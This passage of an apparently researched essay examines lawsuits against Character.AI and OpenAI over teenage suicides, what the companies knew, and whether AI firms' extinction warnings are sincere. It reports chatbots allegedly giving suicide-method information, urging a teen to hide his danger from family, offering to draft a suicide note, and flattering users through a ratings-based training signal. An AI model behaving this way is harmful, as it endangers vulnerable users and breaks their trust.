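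Conway also held that the app counted as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, which included the lack of age checks and characters that insisted they were real people. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. She dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* also reports.

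In January 2026 Character.AI, both founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). A trial might have made Google's reports public. Without one, outsiders know roughly what Google's staff worried about in 2021, but not what its executives thought when they licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in a $2.7 billion deal in August 2024.

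Character.AI had also resisted disclosure during the case. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that she had not been allowed to see her son's final words because the company said they were confidential "trade secrets". It is hard to see what trade secret a boy's own messages could contain. The company was not hiding them from the court, however, since her lawyers had read them, and part of his last exchange with the chatbot appears in Conway's order.

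### Character.AI after its bankruptcy

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. The ban may have been right, but the company made the decision under heavy pressure. By then Garcia had been suing it for a year, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, was investigating chatbots' effects on children.

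A year later, on October 12, 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days after that, a large group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI had marketed its app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. The states are accusing the company of concealing risks as tobacco companies did, but they did so in a notice reserving their right to object to a sale, and no court has ruled on the claim. The Kentucky Attorney General is suing the company and its founders separately in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies*.

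The sale has caused a dispute about users' data. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that Character.AI holds account information and chat logs for about 21 million people, at least 2.1 million of them minors. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, saying the company had promised never to sell them (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

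On December 2, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition the winning bidder. The buyer offered more than $32 million and plans to keep the app running. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised that no under-18 accounts or data would go to the buyer. The court is due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8.

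Character.AI didn't say in that announcement what will happen to the minors' records. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but could destroy the best evidence of what the company was able to see. The data include "risk scores" for users, according to Harrison Dupré. If these scores measured the risk of self-harm and not, say, fraud, they would be important evidence of what Character.AI knew.

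### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about suicide. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In the amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see that he was in danger and offered to draft a suicide note. They make three main claims about what the company knew and did.

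#### Shortened testing

The Raines say Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to compete with Google. According to their original complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2025), this "made proper safety testing impossible". Plaintiffs in later suits, including Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of testing into a week and that Altman overruled his safety team. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes an employee as saying the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe".

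The Washington Post reported that remark in July 2024, before any of these suits were filed. OpenAI said at the time that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. So there is fairly good evidence that the testing was rushed. But the tests the Post described were meant to catch catastrophic dangers, such as help with weapons, so another month of them might have revealed nothing about how the model would respond to a lonely teenager over several months.

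Both complaints also quote a warning from Jan Leike, a safety researcher who was leaving OpenAI, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". They then describe the rushed launch of GPT-4o as if it came after the warning, although Leike posted it four days after the launch. The warning supports the claim that OpenAI's safety culture was weak, but Altman can't have ignored it when he approved the launch.

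#### Changes to the rules on self-harm

OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT are now called the Model Spec. The family's lawyers set out how those rules changed in a summary of the amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025):

| Period | Rule on self-harm, as the Raines' lawyers describe it |
|---|---|
| 2022 to May 2024 | Refuse, for example by saying "I can't answer that" |
| From May 8, 2024 | Let users feel heard, do not "change or quit the conversation", and do not encourage or enable self-harm |
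| From February 12, 2025 | Take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm; self-harm no longer on the list of banned content |

The lawyers call these changes a deliberate removal of safeguards to keep users engaged. Their point about the conflict in the 2024 rule is reasonable, because a chatbot that must keep talking about suicide but never make it easier needs much better judgment than one that refuses.

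But their account leaves out some of the text. Under the 2024 rule, the model was also supposed to encourage people to seek support and give them details of crisis services. The 2025 version kept a separate section against encouraging self-harm. A flat refusal isn't obviously safer, since someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may take it as a rejection. OpenAI may have made these changes in good faith but misjudged how its model would apply them.

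The rules are also poor evidence of concealment, because OpenAI published them. The lawyers' own summary links to the copies on the company's website. Anyone could have read them and objected, though few parents would have known to look. Reporters got Meta's chatbot rules only through a leak.

#### Messages that the software flagged

The Raines' claim about OpenAI's monitoring software comes closest to the tobacco test of knowledge. They say the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Tech Policy Press reports that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family says that OpenAI could have ended the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, and that the company uses similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg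 Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

The family first published these numbers before discovery, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI's systems recorded the scores at the time or the lawyers got them later by running the messages through OpenAI's software. The lawyers also estimate that in April Adam had 300 chats a day, 17% of them with self-harm language. That is about 50 a day, far more than 20 flags a week, so the two counts must measure different things.

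ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, according to the suit (Fortune, 2025). The count presumably includes replies urging him to get help as well as harmful ones, and only the full logs can show how many there were of each.

#### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI has denied that its product was responsible for Adam's death, as Nolan notes. In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, the company said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had shown signs of risk, including suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT. It argued that he bypassed its safeguards and broke its terms of use, which barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

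The first two points are relevant to cause if the logs confirm them. The argument about terms of use is much weaker as a moral defence, because any company with a popular homework tool should expect some depressed teenagers to use it.

On the day Adam's family sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can "degrade" in long ones. It conceded that there had been cases "where content that should have been blocked wasn't", as Gizmodo reports. This admission helps the family, but OpenAI was writing about its product in general and did not admit that its safeguards had failed Adam. The post also doesn't establish when the company discovered the problem. The admission would be much more damaging if staff had measured the weakness before April 2025.

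The Raines' claims remain unproven. Many other claims have followed, and California's courts are handling a large group of the private suits against OpenAI together.

### The newer suits

The 2026 cases allege several kinds of harm. In June a mother sued over her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. A man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to try to end his life (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old. Another family alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to stop taking the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

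States have also begun to sue. Florida was the first, in June, and eight more followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and of using sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users, to make people dependent.

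States made much the same accusation against Meta. Nine states have accused OpenAI, but the eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so those eight should count as roughly one investigation. The states also rely on whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers, which is weaker than proof that its executives knew.

What employees knew is clearer in a case involving violence against other people. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described gun violence to ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal reported. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not call the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia,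 and families have since sued OpenAI.

OpenAI does not dispute that its staff reviewed the account, and it later said it would have reported the account under the looser criteria it has since adopted. But hindsight may make the employees who wanted to call the police look wiser than they could have seemed in June 2025, when they had only the messages and could not tell which of many violent fantasies was real.

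### What it means to "know" when every conversation is recorded

Cigarette makers knew that smoking killed people, but they couldn't monitor individual customers to see whom it was killing. A chatbot company can have information that a particular user is in danger within seconds, without anyone at the company being aware of it. Knowing the general risk, holding information about one user, and having an employee who is aware of that information are three different levels of knowledge, and lawyers on both sides have an interest in blurring them.

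An automated flag is a score that software attaches to a message. It proves that the company had the information and had built something to detect it, but not that a person read the message. In the August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that human reviewers look at conversations in which users plan to harm others, but that it did not report self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. So it is quite possible that nobody at OpenAI saw what Adam Raine wrote. That would not excuse the company, because it decided what its software should do with a flag, but the failure would lie in the system's design rather than in someone's decision not to help him.

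Staff become aware of a threat when an employee reads the conversation, as happened with Van Rootselaar. The company then has a record of a human judgment, and perhaps of a disagreement about what to do. Employees can still misjudge how serious a threat is, and their views may never reach anyone who speaks for the company.

The tobacco judges gave most weight to what executives knew, but that knowledge rarely has to be about one user. It would be enough for an executive to know that the product often harms people in distress and then tell parents it is safe. The New York Times reported that in March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from users about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, and that Altman asked colleagues to look into it. He had some warning of unusual behaviour before Adam Raine died, but the emails, as the Times described them, were not about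 suicide.

The Lines complaint also repeats an accusation by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever was describing how Altman dealt with colleagues. His accusation is a reason to check Altman's statements carefully, but it isn't evidence that Altman knew users were dying.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was 1.2 million people a week. If a trained reviewer spent five minutes on each, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff. That would be expensive but possible for a company of OpenAI's size. Companies sometimes suggest that they have too many conversations to review, but privacy is a better objection, since many of those 1.2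 million people might stop confiding in ChatGPT, and perhaps in anyone, if they knew a stranger would read what they wrote.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI has published several unflattering facts about itself, including the weekly estimate, and it started doing so before anyone had sued it over a death. In August 2024 it warned in its safety report on GPT-4o, known as a system card, that users might become emotionally reliant on the model. OpenAI's testers had seen people use language that suggested they were forming a bond with it.

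In March 2025 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released two studies of emotional reliance. In one, researchers used software to analyse nearly 40 million interactions and found that emotional use was rare and concentrated among a small group of users. In the other, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

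The researchers randomly assigned participants to a text or voice version and to types of conversation, but participants chose how long to spend. Lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more, as unhappy teenagers may spend more time on Instagram. The study also included only adults. Still, OpenAI helped produce the result and allowed its publication, whereas Meta did not publish Project Mercury.

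On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, and the new signal seems to have weakened the one that had kept flattery in check.

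Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and a small user trial suggested people liked the model, so the company went ahead. None of the checks it used to decide on a launch tested for sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and admitted it had made the wrong decision.

The company admitted that staff had doubts and that it preferred the figures showing that users were pleased, but it did not say that the testers had predicted any injury. The update came out two weeks after Adam Raine's death, so it can't have affected him, though his parents allege that the earlier version was sycophantic too.

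| What OpenAI disclosed | When | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Users may become emotionally reliant on GPT-4o | August 2024 | The model had been out for three months |
| Heavy use goes with loneliness and dependence | March 2025 | Garcia had sued Character.AI, but no similar suit against OpenAI was widely known |
| Some testers doubted the sycophantic update | May 2025 | Users had mocked and criticised the update in public |
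| Safeguards can weaken in long conversations | August 2025 | The Raines had sued the same day |
| 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning | October 2025 | The FTC had opened its inquiry, and the Raines had amended their complaint five days earlier |

OpenAI disclosed general risks early and without much pressure. It released the facts that would have been most useful to a worried parent, such as how many users are suicidal and when the safeguards fail, only after a family had sued. The October post had some value beyond public relations, because it reported that the previous model had met OpenAI's own standards in only 77% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. But OpenAI published that score only once it could also report 91% for its new model.

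The company could have produced the weekly estimate sooner, because it already had the logs and the software to search them. But it may not have tried to count suicidal users until the lawsuits made the number important. If an earlier count turns up in discovery, the timing of the estimate will look much worse.

### How far the tobacco comparison fits

OpenAI knew by August 2024 that people might depend on its chatbot emotionally, and by 2025 that large numbers of suicidal people were using it. This means it knew of a risk, whereas tobacco executives had internal research showing that their product caused disease. Nobody has yet published a comparable finding from inside OpenAI. The public record is thinner for Character.AI and Google, because the settlement came before a trial and because the fears of Google's engineers in 2021 are not the same as knowledge about the finished app.

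Public statements will probably be the hardest part of the states' case. To match the tobacco case, the states would need to identify a particular assurance of safety and show that whoever approved it knew it was misleading or didn't care whether it was. OpenAI can reply that it had published its rules and warned about reliance. But a parent who saw only an app store's age rating would have learned none of that, so the company may still have misled people who never read technical reports. Whether it did depends largely on the wording of its marketing, which the courts have yet to weigh.

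OpenAI has also withheld less than Meta did. It has published studies and a post about the sycophantic update, while similar material from Meta reached the public only through leaks and lawsuits. But nobody outside OpenAI can check its weekly estimate, and it hasn't published what happened to the users its software flagged. Character.AI looks less open, because it claimed that a dead boy's messages were a trade secret. That was one dispute in one lawsuit, though, and it doesn't show that the company hid research.

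### Whether a chatbot caused a death

Suicide is as serious a harm as any that smoking causes, so the last test is whether the chatbot caused it. A jury can read in the logs what the chatbot wrote, minute by minute, whereas the jurors in the Los Angeles case against Meta had to infer the effect of years of scrolling. If a chatbot told a boy not to let his family see how much danger he was in, it plausibly removed a chance for someone to save him.

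But a log shows only what the chatbot said, not what would have happened without it. OpenAI says Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT. Setzer's parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media. In Setzer's last exchange, the character asked him to "come home". For Setzer the phrase seems to have meant dying, while the model was probably continuing a love story. The exchange supports the complaint that the design was dangerous for a child who believed the character was real, but it is weak evidence that anyone at the company foresaw his death.

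Altman has estimated that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and then die by suicide. The Raines' lawyers list this among the red flags OpenAI had, but Altman based the number on a worldwide figure of 15,000 suicides a week, not on chat records. He assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, like a tenth of everybody else. That calculation would give about 1,500 even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, or if it caused some deaths and prevented as many others.

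The same figures show how hard it is to predict which users will die. Even if all 1,500 were among the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, only about one in 800 of those people would die that week. Software can flag people who need help, but it can't identify which of them are about to die. A company can still act on the flags, for instance by ending any discussion of methods and offering everyone flagged a way to reach a person.

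A family suing a chatbot maker usually has to prove that the chatbot was a substantial cause of the death, not the only one. A jury could reasonably decide that it was in one case and not in another, depending on what the chatbot said and what else was happening in the person's life. A verdict for one family would not establish whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of suicides overall. Researchers could study that by randomly giving some consenting adults a more cautious version of the chatbot and comparing how often each group reports suicidal thoughts. Only the companies can easily run such an experiment at the necessary scale.

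## Three views of what hidden present-day harms say about warnings of catastrophe

In May 2023 the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The more than 350 signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023), as well as Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Capital Brief, *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*). OpenAI and Google have since faced lawsuits over the deaths of young chatbot users.

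People disagree about what to conclude when a company hides present harms and also warns of catastrophe. Some argue that a company that hides harm to its users deserves no trust when it warns of something bigger. Others argue that companies usually understate danger, so if one says its product might kill everyone, the true risk is probably at least as bad. A third possibility is that the hidden harms and the warnings have little to do with each other. All three views apply only if the company did hide something, and nobody has proved that OpenAI did.

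### Warnings as advertising

Some of the best-known critics of the warnings study the harm AI does now. In March 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Timnit Gebru, the researcher who lost her job at Google, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, responded with colleagues in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also listed harms the letter had ignored, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data to train the models and the growing power of a few companies.

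They also objected to talk of "powerful digital minds" because it encourages people to blame the machine rather than the company that built it. This matters in the lawsuits over chatbots. If a chatbot encouraged a boy to keep a secret from his parents, a court needs to know who trained it, on what instructions, and who decided it was ready to release.

Bender later made a harsher accusation with the sociologist Alex Hanna in *The AI Con*. They describe a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such talk "a ruse" that leaves people awed by the technology and too distracted to notice what it is already doing. One of their examples is Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in 2020 because facial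 recognition software had wrongly matched his photograph to a thief's.

The argument is that companies risk more by admitting present harms than by warning of a distant disaster. A company that admits to hurting its users may have to compensate them and change a profitable product. A warning takes "far less sacrifice", as Flux puts it, and also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes the technology journalist Natasha Lomas, who observed that executives at rival companies were happy to speak together about extinction but much less willing to discuss harms their tools were already causing.

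The warnings don't seem to deter investors. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026. The essay is very unlikely to have brought in the money by itself, since a deal of this size takes longer than that to negotiate. The article argues that calling a technology the most consequential in history is both a caution and "an investor's dream".

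Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging app, helped organise protests at Google before leaving in 2019. She says the company forced her out, which it denies. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she criticised Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google to warn about the technology. She said he had not supported colleagues who took real risks to oppose existing harms. At a Washington Post event in October 2023, where Frances Haugen also spoke, Whittaker accused the industry of running "a full-on media operations campaign" to replace concern about social harms with science fiction (*The Futurist Summit*).

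Some evidence suggests that companies have made their products sound scarier than they are. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 includes an alarming story about the model's behaviour but leaves out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026). Writers such as Yuval Noah Harari then repeat accounts like this to large audiences. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, so the magazine suspects that they include the scary parts as advertising. That may be true of this story, but advertising doesn't easily explain why OpenAI used a later card to warn that people might become emotionally reliant on its chatbot.

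Tobacco companies wanted people to think that the danger of their products was unproven. If the critics are right, AI companies instead want people to think about a different danger. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, writes that most twentieth-century businesses defended harmful products by sowing doubt, whereas the AI industry "floods the zone with potential future risks".

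Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, explains why such warnings spread so easily. He coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into threats. LeCun (2023) describes it as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". Vinsel was complaining less about companies than about critics and academics. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he argued in 2024 that many of them say they care about harm but study fashionable technologies that hardly anyone uses yet.

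His idea can also be used against Meta's critics. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which introduces an interview with him, counts social media among the technologies that people hype by saying that they could ruin us all. Critics who say that an app can override a teenager's will are also giving advertisers a reason to pay for it. Their accusation may still be true, and so may warnings about AI that make the technology sound powerful.

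### Objections to the advertising theory

Warnings of AI catastrophe are older than the AI companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because these concerns go back decades, according to openparliament.ca. People who worried about dangerous AI before there was anything to sell can't have been advertising it. But a company can exploit a fear it did not invent, so this history is better evidence of the researchers' motives than of today's executives' motives. Krueger allows that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

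Critics also argue that the companies don't act as if they believe their own warnings. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, says that a company that truly expected its product to cause widespread harm would have to stop at once and try to stop its rivals too. In Newport's view, a company that doesn't expect such harm is frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. The New Republic similarly calls Amodei's proposals, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, too modest for somebody who believes that AI could soon destabilise civilisation.

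This is a strong moral argument but a weaker test of what someone believes, because people often keep doing things they think are dangerous. An executive may believe that a rival would build the same system with less care, and may accept that belief more easily because it is profitable. Krueger thinks the chief executives are frightened and want someone to step in and end the race, but generally don't expect that to happen. The New Republic weakens its own argument by saying that no company could stop even if it wanted to. If that is right, Amodei's carrying on does not show that he is insincere.

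Part of the critics' case has also become less convincing. Hanna and Bender's Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls with no ability to reason. Models have become far more capable since then, so claims about their power are harder to dismiss as sales talk. But the complaint about neglected harms doesn't depend on the models being weak, and a more capable chatbot may do more damage to a vulnerable user.

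### Whether catastrophe stories distract the public

Bender, Hanna and Whittaker all say that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from present harm. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

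Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, or how large the impact would be.

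The table gives the main effects of reading the catastrophe headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they also corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Change in average rating | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
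| | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | Third | +0.11 | No |

If catastrophe stories distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Only one did, in the second experiment (−0.42), and the drop narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, which used the same question, the rating did not fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as *more* capable of causing immediate harm, which fits the argument of *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*.

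Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to cause it, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if the catastrophe is human extinction. Many of them may not have taken that possibility very seriously.

These experiments are good evidence that reading a few frightening headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about governments. A person can rate both worries highly, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on extinction has one less day for chatbots and children. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but says it leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

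Warnings of extinction did not stop governments from acting on present-day harms, though governments might have acted sooner without them. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, notes that extinction came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. In the years that followed, California regulated how chatbots handle suicidal users, 47 states settled with Meta and nine sued OpenAI.

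### Warnings as admissions

People give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. A used-car dealer who says a car's brakes are bad is probably telling the truth, while one who calls the car reliable tells the buyer very little. Cigarette makers denied the dangers of their product, whereas an AI company that says its technology might kill everybody is speaking against its own interest, and may be telling the truth for the same reason as the dealer who admits the brakes are bad.

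Evidence of concealment can strengthen this argument, because a company that tends to hide danger will probably admit only as much as it has to. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* points out that AI companies do much of the research on AI safety themselves and have become more secretive about the results. They may therefore have found risks that they haven't disclosed, as tobacco companies did.

The argument depends on the warnings harming the companies that issue them, and the harm varies with the audience. Investors have not punished Anthropic. It raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and by September it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A general warning can also protect a company that is about to sell shares, because investors who knew of a risk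 have a weaker legal case if they later lose money.

The 2023 statement was also easy to sign because it didn't commit anybody to anything. Lomas noted that it didn't call for a pause. A company may also welcome regulation if it can afford to comply more easily than its smaller rivals. Hanna and Bender describe the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House that summer as "toothless".

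Warning of catastrophe can also hurt AI companies, however. Capital Brief describes AI leaders as baffled that the public has taken their warnings at face value, which suggests that they didn't expect the hostility. A company that has said its own systems might kill people will also struggle to argue in court after a disaster that nobody could have foreseen it. That legal risk matters only if a disaster happens and the courts survive it, so it may not influence executives much today.

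In February 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from federal contracts because the company would not let it use Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. This shows that Anthropic will give up money for at least some of its stated principles. But the government was punishing it for limiting what customers could do with its models, not for saying that AI might cause extinction.

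Employees who warn of catastrophe may suffer more for it than their companies do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. Axios reports that many people took this as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing before the share sale.

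Hubinger's post claims that AI could soon kill everybody and that Anthropic has no plan to control it. Investors may like the first claim, because it implies that the company's technology is immensely powerful. The second is a much better candidate for a statement against interest, because it implies that the company isn't ready for what it is building, and it is hard to see why a marketing department would want that published.

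Even a sincere admission doesn't show that the true risk is worse than the stated one. Companies understate harms that people could blame on them, but they routinely exaggerate what their products will be able to do, and a forecast of catastrophe contains some of both errors. A company's hiding of harm to its users is a reason to expect understatement, but it is little evidence of how much the company exaggerates, which could be the larger error.

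### Why little may carry over

*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* takes a strong form of the third position. Part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it dismisses arguments about "the schemes of corporate executives" as irrelevant to how smart machines would behave. A milder form of the position is that executives' honesty matters, but their record on present-day harms probably reveals little about warnings of catastrophe.

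One reason for doubt is that the strongest evidence of concealment concerns Meta, while the loudest warnings come from other companies. Goudarzi and Capital Brief, in their accounts of the 2023 statement, name the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he praised the idea of criti-hype. The families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine sued Character.AI, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Someone who distrusts Anthropic's warnings because of what Meta did with its research on teenagers is judging the industry rather than Anthropic.

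Different people within a company may also be responsible for what it says about each kind of harm. Lawyers and product managers decide what to say about injured users, while safety researchers write most of what the company publishes about catastrophe. This defence works better for a large company such as Google than for OpenAI, because Altman signed the extinction statement and is personally a defendant in the Raines' lawsuit.

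The evidence for present harms also differs from the evidence for a future catastrophe. Chat logs can show what happened to a user, and a company that has read them knows something it can hide. Executives can only forecast a catastrophe, so they may be frank about the possibility simply because they have no embarrassing facts to hide.

Finally, the two kinds of statement carry different legal risks. An admission that a chatbot harmed suicidal teenagers could be read to a jury next year, whereas a prediction that AI in general might cause extinction doesn't yet give anybody grounds to sue for an injury. A cautious lawyer could advise silence about the teenagers and have no objection to the prediction. The contrast that Lomas noticed could therefore appear even in a company whose executives fully believe their warnings.

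These differences are large, but the ability to hide research probably carries over. A company that has learned to keep its research on users private can use the same confidentiality agreements and legal reviews to withhold a frightening test result. Its record should therefore make people more suspicious when it says a new model is safe, which is different from doubting its warnings that AI is dangerous.

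### How far concealment should change anyone's mind

Suppose someone is 70% confident that a company's warnings are sincere, then learns that it concealed a present-day harm. How far that confidence should fall depends on how often sincere and insincere companies would each conceal such a harm, and this is where the three views disagree.

Suppose 100 companies warn of catastrophe, 70 of them sincere and 30 not. If 60% of the sincere companies and 80% of the insincere ones conceal harm to users, that makes 42 sincere and 24 insincere companies, so about 64% of the companies concealing harm are sincere. If only 20% of the sincere companies conceal harm, the numbers are 14 and 24, and the sincere share falls to about 37%.

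| Sincere companies that conceal | Insincere companies that conceal | Confidence in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 64% |
| 20% | 80% | 37% |
| 80% | 60% | 76% |

All the numbers are invented. The result depends only on the ratio between the first two columns, not on how common concealment is among companies in general, so it would still be 64% if the rates were 15% and 20%.

The last row describes the only case in which concealment could itself be a sign of sincerity. Executives who believe that they must build advanced AI before somebody more reckless does might hide almost anything that could slow them down. This is possible, but showing that sincere companies hide more than cynical ones would take good evidence. People who find the warnings more credible because companies understate danger are usually basing their argument on what companies stand to lose by giving the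 warning, not on the concealment.

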